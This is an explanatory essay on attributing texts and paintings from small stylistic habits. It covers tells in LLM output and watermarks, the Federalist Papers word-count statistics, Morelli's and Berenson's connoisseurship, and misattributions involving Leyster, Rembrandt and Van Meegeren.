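# Identifying which AI model produced an output from small habits of style

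## What it means to attribute a text by its small habits

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying the maker of a work whose origin is uncertain. Documents such as a contract, a letter or a server log settle many cases. When there are none, people have long looked at small habits in the work itself. The nineteenth-century Italian critic Giovanni Morelli attributed paintings by the way the painter drew ears and fingernails. Stylometry applies a similar method to texts by counting features of style, such as how often a writer uses "by" or "upon". Large language models now produce so much text that researchers also try to identify which model wrote a text when there are no records of its origin.

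A small habit is a tell if it helps identify a text's source, even though nobody put it there for that purpose. A model's tells might include a favourite adverb, a stock opening, a way of laying out lists or a recurring mistake. Tells shift the odds between candidates, sometimes by a lot. Statisticians worked out how to calculate that shift decades before anyone needed it for AI, while studying a set of eighteenth-century political essays.

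### Where a model's habits come from

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. A component called the tokenizer splits the user's request into tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these steps.

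A model makes so many word choices in a long text that even a slight difference in probabilities becomes visible. Suppose one model starts 2% of its sentences with "however" and another 6%. A reader can learn almost nothing from a single sentence about which model wrote it. But in 500 sentences, the first model would start about 10 with "however" and the second about 30.

The probabilities come from training, and habits can enter at any stage of a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text. In pre-training, the model learns from that text and becomes a "base model". Developers then refine it in post-training with chosen examples and with rewards for the outputs they want, and much of its manner of answering comes from this stage.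 Finally, they combine the model with other software to make a product.

Data cleaning leaves some of the most obvious traces in a model's output. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained classifiers to tell apart the outputs of six families of base models, and looked at which tokens the simplest classifier relied on most. For the Sarashina2 family, one of these tokens was "XXXX", which often replaces a masked e-mail address or telephone number. For Mistral, several were the hash signs that mark headings in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The researchers attributed such features to how each developer curated and preprocessed its data.

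Differences in training data are not the whole explanation. Suzuki and colleagues also trained models on identical data, with the same design and tokenizer, and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training texts. A classifier still picked the right one of three such models about 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When the researchers varied these two factors separately, the order of the texts affected word frequencies more than the initial weights did. The tells are faint, and these were base models, which lack the post-training of a commercial chatbot. Still, the results suggest that even perfect control of the training data would not remove every tell.

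The tokenizer can also give a model habits, because it determines the units in which the model writes. A rare surname may be one token in one vocabulary and four in another, and a model that writes the name in four tokens has more chances to make a mistake.

Instructions can also affect a model's habits. Many products put a system prompt, a text written by the developer, in front of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the web and mobile apps for its Claude models do this, but updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which programmers use to reach the models directly. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two successive versions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and picked out a line telling Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison had quoted the same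 line in a comparison of Claude prompts that April. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, looked at the instructions on lists and bold type and concluded that the quirks a prompt writer has to deal with keep changing. Someone who recognises Claude by its "genuinely" might therefore succeed with text from the API and fail with text from the app, although the same model wrote both.

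### Attribution, detection and watermarks

Attribution names the model, model family or laboratory that produced a text, while detection decides only whether a person or an AI produced it. The two tasks can require different tells. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, tried both on encyclopaedia-style texts ten sentences long, with a series of two-way tests and one seven-way test. They found that the models' grammar was more uniform than human writers'. That uniformity is useful for detection, but to the extent that all the models share it, it cannot separate one from another. A word that only one model overuses can help identify that model, but a detector built on it would miss every other model.

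Attribution is much easier in a closed set, where the tester knows the true source is among the candidates. In an open set the true source may be missing, so the best match may only be the closest of several wrong candidates.

A watermark, unlike a tell, is a signal that somebody inserts on purpose. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known scheme that uses a pseudo-random rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Anyone who has the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

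The designer of a watermark can work out its rate of false alarms in advance. For a tell, somebody has to measure that rate on text of the right kind, and the result may not hold for the next batch. The advantage of tells is that an investigator can look for them in text that nobody marked. Liu and colleagues describe conclusions reached this way as generally probabilistic, without the guarantees that cryptography can give. They also point out that the vocabulary is confusing. Many researchers call a model's tells its "fingerprints", but some use "fingerprinting" for a type of watermark in which a developer trains the model to answer secret trigger phrases in a set way.

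### What makes a habit useful: the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging the state of New York to ratify the United States Constitution. The authorship of twelve remained in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Lists attributed to Hamilton, saying who wrote which essay, appeared in print only after his death, and Madison waited another decade before making his own claim. The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, used the dispute mainly to test statistical methods. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, judged their book on the subject still unequaled "in some respects" more than forty years later. Mosteller and Wallace had a computer for the calculations but no electronic text. According to Cook (2025), in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*,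 they cut a printed copy into individual words and counted the pieces.

A useful tell has to be consistent within one source and differ between sources. It should not depend on the subject, and it should be hard to notice or imitate. Average sentence length doesn't help distinguish Hamilton from Madison, who wrote in the same ornate style and averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. The word "war" fails because its rate depends on the topic, ranging from zero to more than 14 per thousand words in both men's writings. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and preferred function words (the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that any subject requires).

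Even function words can mislead. Madison generally used "by" more often than Hamilton did, so a high rate points to Madison. But Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 83 is about trial by jury, and the phrase "by jury" appears in it 36 times, according to *Introduction to Probability*, a textbook chapter that reworks the case. Without that phrase, the rate of "by" falls to about 7 per thousand words, which is ordinary for Hamilton.

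The best single word Mosteller and Wallace found for telling Hamilton from Madison was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words, and Madison about once in 6,000. It has little to do with any subject, and few readers would notice it. Editors can still change how often such a word appears without meaning to. The book edition on which the counts mostly relied had dropped an "upon" from the newspaper text of No. 58, and putting it back cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. Hamilton, who prepared that edition, also inserted one of the two instances of "whilst", a word typical of Madison, in No. 51. Both changes made the essays look more like Madison's.

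### How much one missing word is worth

Suppose a disputed paper runs to 2,000 words and never uses "upon". We can measure how strongly that favours Madison with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one candidate wrote the paper than if the other did.

The simplest model of word counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If a writer's average for a paper of this length is λ occurrences, the probability of exactly x occurrences is e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, and the probability of none is e^(−λ). For Hamilton λ is 2 × 3 = 6. For Madison it is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The rest is arithmetic:

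| "Upon" in 2,000 words | Probability if Hamilton | Probability if Madison | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.717 | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.239 | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.0044 | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

Hamilton's rate is 18 times Madison's, so each additional "upon" multiplies the ratio by 18 in Hamilton's favour. A total of two occurrences leaves the odds between the two men almost unchanged.

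The ratio of 289 to 1 from one absent word is too high, because the Poisson model assumes that a writer's rate never changes from paper to paper, and real word counts vary more than that. The 36 Madison essays in *Introduction to Probability*, a somewhat different collection from the original one, contain "upon" an average of 1.25 times each. A Poisson distribution with that average predicts that about 29% of them would lack the word, but half of them lack it. Differences in length account for some of the excess, but an uncommon word is also more likely to appear in a document once it has already appeared there.

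Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied on the negative binomial distribution, which allows for more spread. It arises, for example, when a writer's rate varies from one piece to the next. The average stays at λ, but the variance grows from the Poisson model's λ to λ(1 + λ/κ), where a smaller κ means more variation. The probability of finding no occurrence becomes (1 + λ/κ)^(−κ). For Hamilton's "upon" they estimated κ at 4.2, from blocks of 200 words. If that value also held for a whole paper, which is a simplification, Hamilton's chance of writing 2,000 words without an "upon" would rise from 0.0025 to 0.024, while Madison's would hardly change. The same evidence would then give a likelihood ratio of about 30 to 1, roughly a tenth of the first answer.

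The difference is far greater for some rarer words. Madison uses "according" unusually often in No. 39. This word alone gives odds of more than 13,000 to 1 for Madison under the Poisson model, but about 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. The second figure is more trustworthy. A modern reanalysis, *Federalist Paper Study*, also found that the negative binomial fitted its word counts better.

Odds of 30 to 1 on a single word are respectable, but a single edit can undo them, so it is safer to combine many words. If the words vary independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, and many pieces of modest evidence can add up to very strong evidence. Mosteller and Wallace began their main study with 165 candidate words and ended with 30. Picking the best words from a large pool is risky because some look good by luck. In a simpler companion analysis, they chose 20 words using about half the papers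 of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. "Upon" held up well, but the words they had judged beforehand to be most dependent on subject lost nearly all their power.

In the main study, Mosteller and Wallace assigned all twelve disputed papers to Madison. They checked the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and their negative binomial model, with one typical set of assumptions, favored the correct author every time. They were surprised that the most common words, such as "to", "of", "by" and "also", contributed more to the result than "upon". The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1 after corrections, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1. The calculated odds for the other ten were much higher, but Mosteller and Wallace allowed for what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the calculations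 or Madison heavily rewriting Hamilton's drafts. Given these possibilities, they wrote, even odds of thousands to one may be somewhat extreme.

Rudman (2012) criticizes the study's choice of texts, arguing that an authorship study should start from the version closest to the author's manuscript. Rudman also objects that this one went outside the Federalist for its samples of both men, with a 20-year gap in Madison's. The criticism has some merit, since 20 of the 50 Madison samples came from one long pamphlet on neutral trade. But the odds for Nos. 51 and 58 remained very large even after the two most damaging changes by editors, and the historian Douglass Adair had already attributed all twelve papers to Madison on documentary evidence. The attribution is probably right, though the exact odds deserve less confidence.

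### When the suspected source is rare

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one candidate over another. The probability that a candidate wrote the text also depends on how plausible that candidate was beforehand. Bayes' theorem accounts for both by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the final odds. For a disputed Federalist paper, with two candidates and no other information, even prior odds are reasonable, and a ratio of 30 to 1 in Madison's favor then makes him about 97% likely to be the author.

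In anonymous text from the internet, even a strong tell can lead to mostly wrong attributions if the model wrote few of the texts. Suppose a tell appears in 99% of model A's texts and 1% of all others, and model A wrote 100 out of 100,000 texts. The tell will appear in 99 of model A's texts and 999 of the others. An investigator who attributes all 1,098 to model A will be right about 9% of the time. If model A had written 1% of the texts, the investigator would be right half the time, and if it had written half of them, 99% of the time.

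*Introduction to Probability* gives a starker case, with invented figures. Suppose Thomas Pynchon wrote one in every 100,000 literary novels of a period, some under other names. A stylometric test recognises 90% of his novels and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Among a million novels, the test would flag about 10,009, and 9 of them would be his.

If a second habit is as strong a sign of model A as the first and independent of it, the odds for model A rise from 1:10 to almost 10:1. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Mosteller and Wallace looked for correlation among their words and suggested cutting the logarithm of the odds by about 9% to allow for it. Two habits of a language model may well have a common cause, such as the same batch of post-training examples. Another model trained on similar examples could then show both habits, and the second would add little evidence.

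The true author may also not be among the candidates. Hamilton and Madison jointly wrote three of the Federalist papers. For one of them, No. 20, the word counts favoured Madison much less clearly than for the other two. Madison's notes suggest that much of the essay came from the English writer Sir William Temple. Mosteller and Wallace could not tell whether Hamilton's words or Temple's had lowered the odds for Madison, since their calculation compared only Hamilton with Madison.

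## How Morelli attributed paintings by ears and fingernails

Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891) qualified in medicine but never practised. He fought in the Italian uprisings of 1848, sat in parliament, and began publishing on art only in his late fifties, with articles on the pictures in a Roman gallery. He signed them Ivan Lermolieff, a near-anagram of his name with a Russian ending, and under that name he was very rude about other experts. According to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*, he reattributed hundreds of works, 46 of them in one Dresden gallery.

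### What Morelli compared, and why

In *Italian Masters in German Galleries*, Morelli introduced his method by discussing his friend Otto Mündler, a critic with a fine memory and great intuition who still made serious mistakes. Morelli blamed the lack of a regular method, without which he thought even the most experienced connoisseur would waver. He wanted reasons that did not depend on a critic's taste, "tangible facts perceptible to every observing eye". He wanted to draw these from the pictures themselves, as many as he could see by each painter, and thought there was little to learn from books on art.

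Morelli argued for studying small forms partly because many paintings were in poor condition. He complained that most of those from the best periods had been crudely restored, so the connoisseur often saw only the "black mask" that a restorer had put over the artist's work. Colour and finish were then poor evidence, but the way a master shaped the parts of the human body remained visible. For the same reason, he urged students to look at drawings, where he thought the artist's own hand showed more clearly.

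Morelli's other argument was about habit. In his study of the Borghese gallery in Rome, he compared painters with speakers and writers, who have favourite words and sayings that they use involuntarily, sometimes where they don't fit. He thought painters have similar peculiarities that they don't notice. Painters plan expression and composition, which everyone looks at and which pupils and copyists try to imitate. Hardly anyone studies an earlobe, so the painter has little reason to vary it and an imitator has little reason to learn it. The art historian Edgar Wind later explained that both are likely to relax when painting such details, and that a copyist who relaxes goes back to his own habits.

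Morelli's best-known examples are Raphael's ears, Botticelli's fingernails and the unusually thick base of the thumb on Titian's men, which he found in some fifty works. Spector's *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis* describes a plate in which Morelli set ears by Leonardo da Vinci beside ears by Lorenzo di Credi. This was a hard test because the two painters had trained in the same Florentine workshop. Morelli also used folds of drapery, landscape backgrounds and colour harmonies as evidence.

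Morelli admitted that learning to see these forms took long practice, like learning a language, and that his method applied only to artists with a style of their own. He dismissed imitators as nonentities, but excluding them is a problem in practice because an unattributed picture may well be by an imitator.

Mazzaferro (2019), in *La vita di Giovanni Morelli nell’Italia del Risorgimento*, a review of Jaynie Anderson's biography, agrees with Anderson that the method grew out of Morelli's medical studies, especially the books of the French anatomist Georges Cuvier. Cuvier held that the parts of an animal are correlated, so that one can infer the shape of a shoulder blade from a fossil claw, and that some parts matter more than others. Morelli adopted both ideas. The idea that some parts matter more applies well to painting, since an ear may be a better guide to a painter than a chin. Correlation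 is a weaker assumption there, because an animal's claw and shoulder have to work together, but a painter of round ears need not paint thick thumbs. We can only find out whether the two go together in one painter's work from pictures whose author we already know.

### The Sleeping Venus

Morelli's most famous attribution concerns a painting in Dresden of a naked woman asleep in a landscape. The museum's catalogue listed it as probably a copy by the seventeenth-century painter Sassoferrato. Joseph Crowe and Giovanni Battista Cavalcaselle, whose history of Italian painting was then the standard work, thought the original was a picture in Darmstadt attributed to Titian. Morelli called the Darmstadt picture a feeble German copy and attributed the Dresden one to Giorgione, a Venetian who died young in about 1510.

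He had first listed the features he considered habitual in Giorgione's work: long oval faces on the women, eyes set rather too close to the nose, fantastic clothes, a hand with an outstretched forefinger, and poetic landscapes with tall trees. He took the list from two small panels in Florence he believed were Giorgione's earliest surviving works. Much of it doesn't apply to this painting, because the figure is a sleeping nude with no outstretched forefinger.

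He listed the details he did use in part of one footnote, and ears were not among them. He wrote that the shape of the thumb was very different in Giorgione and in Titian, and that this one was Giorgione's. He also considered the pinched pleats of the white cloth and the red-brown cloth with a gold border typical of Giorgione. He matched the oval of the face to the Madonna in Giorgione's altarpiece at Castelfranco and to another Madonna in Madrid, and a streak of light on the houses to one in the picture now called *The Tempest*.

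There was also written evidence. In 1525 an anonymous Venetian, since identified as Marcantonio Michiel, described a canvas in Jeronimo Marcello's house that showed a naked Venus asleep in a landscape with Cupid. He wrote that Giorgione had painted it and that Titian had finished the landscape and the Cupid. More than a century later, Carlo Ridolfi described the same picture in the same house, with the Cupid at Venus's feet. The Dresden picture no longer had a Cupid, but the museum's catalogue recorded that one had been at her feet when the painting arrived, and that a restorer had removed it because it was so badly damaged.

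Morelli suggested that the picture had come to Dresden as a Titian because an owner had renamed it in the early eighteenth century, when Titian was the more valuable name. Titian's famous Venus in Florence lies in nearly the same pose, which would have made the change easy to believe. Morelli thought Titian had copied that pose from Giorgione.

The records are stronger evidence than the thumb, because few paintings would match both descriptions by chance. But a good copy of Giorgione's picture would match them just as well, so Morelli still needed the forms and quality of the painting to show that this was the original. That part of his case depends on comparisons with other paintings, and one of them was weak, because he had himself reattributed the Madrid Madonna from another painter to Giorgione, and most scholars now attribute it to the young Titian. Brown (2008), in *Connoisseurship*,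 warns against this kind of circular reasoning, in which a critic attributes a work by its likeness to others and then uses it as a standard for the next attribution.

Morelli said he had recognised Giorgione's work before he knew of the Venetian's note. If so, the note independently confirmed his attribution, but we have only Morelli's word for the order of events.

Nobody now attributes the painting to Sassoferrato. For a long time most scholars attributed the figure to Giorgione and the landscape mainly to Titian, roughly in line with the note of 1525. In this century many have come to think that Titian also painted much of the figure, so Giorgione's share is uncertain.

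### Berenson's ranking of features

The American critic Bernard Berenson met Morelli in 1890 and became, in the words of the Dictionary of Art Historians' *Morelli, Giovanni*, "perhaps the most important exponent" of his method. Berenson's essay "Rudiments of Connoisseurship", which he printed as a fragment in *The study and criticism of Italian art. Second series* (1902), turns Morelli's scattered remarks into a system. The connoisseur starts from works of undoubted authorship and looks for traits that recur in them and do not appear in the work of other masters. Berenson then sorted the possible traits into three groups:

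| Usefulness for attribution | Features |
|---|---|
| Most useful | Ears, hands, folds of drapery, landscape |
| Less useful | Hair, eyes, nose, mouth |
| Least useful | Skull, chin, structure and movement of the figure, architecture, colour, light and shade |

A feature ranks high as evidence of who painted a picture if it does not express emotion, attract attention or follow fashion. The painter should also be able to paint it by habit, and imitators should be unlikely to copy it, either because it is so slight or because the artist is too obscure to imitate. The ear does well on all of these criteria, whereas the mouth expresses emotion and hair follows fashion. Mosteller and Wallace later looked for much the same qualities in words, so they preferred "upon" to "war".

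The ranking depends on the period. A painter may paint landscape out of habit when it is a strip of background behind a saint, but is unlikely to when it is the subject of the picture. Berenson also thought that the nearly mechanical tests were less useful for greater artists, and that a sense of quality mattered more than any of the tests.

*A Free Art History Course* describes how he used the method in 1907 to attribute a Virgin and Child to the Florentine painter Masaccio. His evidence included a seated figure, pointing hands and angels' very low-set ears, all of which resembled those in Masaccio's frescoes in the Brancacci chapel. Nobody has contested the attribution. However, he was comparing a panel painting with frescoes, some of which Filippino Lippi had finished.

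### Ginzburg's "Clues"

The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg brought Morelli a much wider audience with a 1979 essay known in English as "Clues". The essay compares Morelli with Sigmund Freud and Sherlock Holmes, who also work from details that other people overlook. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Cardboard Box", Holmes examines two severed ears that a woman has received by post, notices that one looks very like her own, and concludes that it came from a close relative. Freud had already written in 1914 that Morelli's technique was closely related to psychoanalysis, which also infers hidden things from overlooked details.

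Ginzburg's explanation is that Morelli, Freud and Conan Doyle had all trained as doctors, and doctors use symptoms that may look trivial to diagnose diseases they cannot see. He traces this reasoning much further back, to hunters reading tracks, and contrasts it with Galileo's physics, which relies on measurement and repeatable events. Someone who reads clues wants to know about a particular animal, patient or painting, so the conclusion is always partly a conjecture, and the skill is hard to put into rules. A passage quoted on the blog Jahsonic lists "a whiff, a glance, an intuition" among the factors that nobody can measure.

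Ginzburg's comparison explains well why small details can matter, but the three cases use those details differently. For Freud, a slip of the tongue has a meaning that the analyst tries to uncover. A way of painting fingernails helps identify a painter if it recurs in that painter's work and is rare in everyone else's. It doesn't need a meaning, and would be a worse guide if it expressed something. Ginzburg also makes connoisseurship sound less teachable than some of it is, since anyone can repeat a count of the word "upon" and could in principle count thumbs too.

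### Details or overall impression?

Wilhelm von Bode, the leading figure in Berlin's museums and Morelli's favourite target, mocked him in 1891 as a quack doctor and complained of an epidemic of "Lermolieffmania". The London Review of Books' *Bernard Berenson* repeats another German critic's nickname for him, the "ear, nose and toe-nail man". These opponents saw Morelli as a pedant who had replaced judgement with a mechanical procedure.

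Max Friedländer, a later Berlin museum director and an authority on early Netherlandish painting, made nearly the opposite complaint. He thought Morelli recognised painters as other connoisseurs did, from the overall impression of a painting, and cited the ears afterwards to persuade people. Friedländer also criticised his own profession. Tauber (2024), in *Wahrlich, ich sage Euch*, quotes his remark that the connoisseur looks like a magician to the layman, enjoys the role and picks up a conjuror's gestures.

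Morelli's own writing gives Friedländer a good deal of support. In 1890 he attributed a portrait of a woman in the Borghese gallery to Giorgione. He first rejected two other painters, one because the picture was too simple for him and the other partly because it was too profound. He wrote that his spirit then met the artist's in the woman's features, that he cried out that only his friend Giorgione could have painted it, and that the picture answered yes. He mentioned the eyebrows and the mouth only after that. The gallery now gives the portrait to Bernardino Licinio. The tone may be partly a joke, since Lermolieff was a comic character and Morelli once described his writings as intellectual entertainment. But he followed the same pattern, in a plainer tone, with a portrait of a young man in Budapest. He at first left it off his list because the damage hid most of the workmanship. Eleven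 years after the first German edition, he leaned towards Giorgione because of its feeling and conception.

How a critic first thinks of a name does not seem to matter, so long as the details then support it. Brown also seems right that an overall impression rests on lines, colours and brushstrokes that people can point to and argue about. But the details must be checked in a way that could rule the name out, because a painting contains dozens of small forms, and a critic who already has a name in mind can usually find a few that fit. Mosteller and Wallace guarded against this by choosing words on half of their papers and testing them on the other half. Morelli had no such safeguard. He wrote that in nearly every case where he had gone wrong, he had misapplied his method or not used it, which makes it very hard for any error to count against the method.

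Critics also objected that artists vary the ears they paint. Brown replies that a painter's typical ear can still identify him wherever he uses it, and that a range of ears may be peculiar to one painter. A painter may also depart from his usual ear for a special reason, such as when identical ears would look odd in a row of figures. Suppose a painter gives 60% of his figures a certain round ear, and his contemporaries give it to 5% of theirs. Finding that ear favours him by 12 to 1, but finding a different ear counts against him by only about 2.4 to 1, so Morelli would be mistaken to reject a picture because one ear was wrong.

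Pupils are harder to tell apart from their master. If a pupil has learned the round ear and uses it for half of his figures, it favours the master over the pupil by just 1.2 to 1, although it still separates both of them from everyone else. Brown replies that critics use such details only after the period and school have narrowed the field, so a feature need not be unique in all of art. Narrowing the field rules out strangers but not an assistant in the same workshop, and Brown accepts that close associates who work in a master's style make judgements of likeness less reliable. Morelli's claim that pupils overlook the small forms may often be true, but it needs checking for each workshop.

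Brown points out that a ruler can measure the paint, but the length of a depicted finger depends on how we read its angle and foreshortening, so a trained viewer still has to decide whether two painted hands are alike. Burke (2025), in *Connoisseurship and Art History*, likewise argues that connoisseurs need to verify intuition with evidence. Details are most useful as part of that evidence, alongside documents and physical tests. Comparing them also requires a large body of securely attributed work. According to an article on the Dix Project website, the method therefore suits comic strips better than Renaissance painting, because readers see so many drawings by one artist that they easily notice when another takes over.

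### How many of the attributions have lasted

Anderson maintains that more than 80% of Morelli's attributions are still valid, which is about the accuracy Morelli claimed for himself. The art historian Mina Gregori holds instead that a much larger share of Cavalcaselle's attributions have survived than of Morelli's. Mazzaferro, who has some training in statistics, considers both claims impossible to verify and calls Anderson's biography "manifestly partisan", but thinks Morelli was right much more often than wrong. Carnevale, in *Giovanni Morelli, the dark connoisseur*, also says that most of Morelli's remarks still hold, but gives no count.

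It is hard to count how many of Morelli's attributions were right. He was wrong to give the *Sleeping Venus* to Giorgione if Titian painted the figure, but in either case he was right to reject the label he found. He also changed his mind between editions. The later connoisseurs who judged his attributions had learned from his books, so they were not independent of him. Some of the evidence is also lost. Morelli reattributed a *Reading Magdalene* in Dresden from Correggio to the Dutch painter Adriaen van der Werff. According to Mazzaferro, the museum then moved it to the basement, where it was destroyed in the Second World War, so no laboratory can now examine it.

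A fairer test would fix the list of pictures in advance and compare every attribution with the current catalogue. Schwartz (2016), in *The transparent connoisseur 4*, did this for Berenson, using the old Italian paintings still in the collection Berenson built with his wife Mary. Schwartz had already noticed from remarks in the catalogue that Berenson was often wrong about his own paintings, although he could examine them as often as he liked.

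## Where the attribution of paintings by eye went wrong

Berenson's mistakes about pictures he owned could have had two kinds of cause. Two painters may share the features a critic relies on, so that even a careful critic cannot tell them apart. Or the features may be enough to identify the right painter, but the critic overlooks them, hopes for a different answer or earns money from one. Most well-known errors involve some of both.

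### Judith Leyster and Frans Hals

Judith Leyster (1609–1660) painted musicians and drinkers in Haarlem, where the older and more famous Frans Hals painted similar subjects with similarly loose brushwork. After her death, the art world forgot her and attributed her paintings to Hals and to her husband, Jan Miense Molenaer. The National Museum of Women in the Arts, which dates most of her paintings to between about 1629 and 1635, attributes the confusion to Hals's influence on her.

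In 1892 the British dealer Thomas Lawrie bought a painting of a carousing couple as a work by Frans Hals. When he cleaned it, he found a monogram under one figure's foot, made up of a J with an L sticking out of it and a shooting star (Artnet News, *How the Art World Rediscovered Judith Leyster*). The star is a pun on Judith Leyster's surname, which means lodestar (The Washington Times, 2009). Lawrie sued the seller, and the new attribution reduced the £4,500 price by about a quarter. The Dutch art historian Cornelis Hofstede de Groot recognised the monogram as Leyster's, and in 1893 he attributed seven paintings to her.

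A monogram is a deliberate mark of identity, so it resembles a watermark more than a tell. It can separate two painters however alike their work is, but only if somebody reads it correctly. Wilhelm von Bode, Morelli's old enemy, had seen Leyster's *Serenade* in 1883, noticed the J in the signature, and attributed the picture to Jan Hals, one of Frans's sons. He chose the best match among the painters he knew of, and Leyster was not one of them. Later mistakes are harder to excuse. Four years after Hofstede de Groot's article, the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam bought her signed and dated *Jolly Toper* as a Hals, and nobody corrected the label until 1927.

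Without a signature, critics have to rely on habits of style, and their attributions are much less stable. George III bought a small *Standing Cavalier* as a work by the Flemish painter Jacob Jordaens. Bode attributed it to Hals, two later specialists disagreed, and a third said it was by Leyster. In 1991 a Leyster scholar attributed a *Youth with a Jug* to her. It may belong to a set of five pictures, and in 2002 other experts attributed three of those to her husband.

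Close associates are hard to tell apart because most of the features a critic can list come from the painters' shared surroundings. The costumes, taverns and brisk brushwork typical of Haarlem around 1630 are about as probable in a Leyster as in a Hals. A long list of these features could not show which of the two painted a picture, even though it looked like strong evidence for Hals.

Past misattributions also distort the set of paintings that critics use for comparison. Suppose a certain way of painting cuffs appears in 60% of Leyster's pictures and 5% of Hals's. If a catalogue of 100 supposed Hals paintings includes ten of hers, about six of her pictures and four or five of his will have those cuffs. The apparent rate for Hals will be about double the true rate, and a critic who learned Hals from that catalogue would mistake one of the best signs of Leyster's work for an occasional habit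 of his.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

Leyster seems to have worked independently for most of her short career, but Rembrandt's pupils had to paint like him, and he sold some of their work. In 1935 Abraham Bredius, then a leading authority on Dutch painting, published a catalogue that attributed more than 600 paintings to Rembrandt. By 1969 another scholar accepted only about 420 as his.

A group of Dutch art historians had started the Rembrandt Research Project the year before to settle the question more systematically. They travelled in pairs to examine the paintings and gathered X-rays, paint samples and counts of the threads in the canvases. They also had tree-ring dates for pictures on oak panels. A specialist measures the ring widths along the panel's edge and matches the sequence to a dated series, which gives the earliest year the tree could have been cut down.

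The team had expected these tests to expose many later imitations, but most of the doubtful pictures were on panels and canvases from Rembrandt's time. The main candidates for painting them, other than Rembrandt, were therefore people in his workshop. His pupils used the same panels and paints as he did, so physical tests of age could do little to distinguish their work from his. The team had to go back to judging how the painter had built up a face or laid in a shadow.

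In its first three volumes, published between 1982 and 1989, the project sorted paintings into three classes: A for Rembrandt, B for undecided cases and C for someone else. It put very few in class B. The team assumed that Rembrandt's style had developed fairly steadily, so a picture that differed too much from others of the same date was probably not his. Such a test will reject some genuine pictures by a painter who experiments. The Poisson model in the Federalist study had a similar flaw, because it allowed too little variation within one author's writing.

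In 1993 the project's four older members left, and Ernst van de Wetering carried it on. He thought Rembrandt's work was more varied than they had allowed, and he dropped the three classes. In the final volume, published in 2014, he restored to Rembrandt about 70 paintings that earlier scholars, including his former colleagues, had rejected or doubted.

Two museums, in The Hague and Nuremberg, own nearly identical portraits of the young Rembrandt in a steel collar. In the first volume of its catalogue, the Rembrandt Research Project, judging by eye, accepted the smoother version in The Hague and treated the one in Nuremberg as a copy. In the 1990s, infrared images of the picture in The Hague showed a careful drawing hidden under the paint. A copyist needs such a guide, but Rembrandt is not known to have used one for his early self-portraits. The project decided that the Nuremberg picture was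 the original, and the museum in The Hague now labels its version a studio copy.

No comparable test exists for most of the 70 restored paintings. Van de Wetering had studied Rembrandt's technique for over forty years, which is a good reason to take him seriously, but so had some of those who disagreed with him. The five members of the earlier team had examined and discussed the pictures together, so their agreement did not amount to five separate confirmations. The New York Review of Books describes the argument over which paintings are Rembrandt's as unresolved, which still seems right for much of the workshop's output. Habits of style are weak evidence of who painted these pictures, because the workshop existed partly to teach those habits.

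### What Van Meegeren gave the experts

The Dutch portraitist Han van Meegeren (1889–1947) chose to forge Johannes Vermeer, whose career had a gap that newly found pictures could fill. Vermeer left only about three dozen paintings, most of them quiet interiors. One early work, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, looks very little like the rest. Scholars suspected that the young Vermeer had travelled to Italy, and Bredius was hoping to find more religious pictures from those years. Van Meegeren painted one, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and took its composition from Caravaggio.

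In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a family estate showed the picture to Bredius, who was then in his eighties. Bredius announced it in the *Burlington Magazine* as perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece, "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer" (reprinted in Essential Vermeer's *Van Meegeren*). He mentioned the signature and the tiny dots of light paint on the bread, a well-known habit of Vermeer's, but said he needed neither to be convinced. The Boymans museum in Rotterdam bought the picture for 520,000 guilders.

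The dots no longer helped to identify a Vermeer, since everyone who studied him knew about them and a forger was sure to include them. The choice of subject did more harm. Experts would have compared a fake interior with the real ones, but they expected an early religious Vermeer to look unusual, so they could excuse almost any difference from his known work as a sign of youth or Italian influence. Van Meegeren's biographer, Jonathan Lopez, points to the taste of the 1930s as an explanation. He argues, in a passage quoted in *Finding the present in the past*, that a good forgery has to include some of the aesthetic prejudices of its own day. The art historian Larry Silver, in caa.reviews, considers Bredius's search for Italian influence at least as important. Both explanations could be true, because a face that suits current taste also looks more like a masterpiece.

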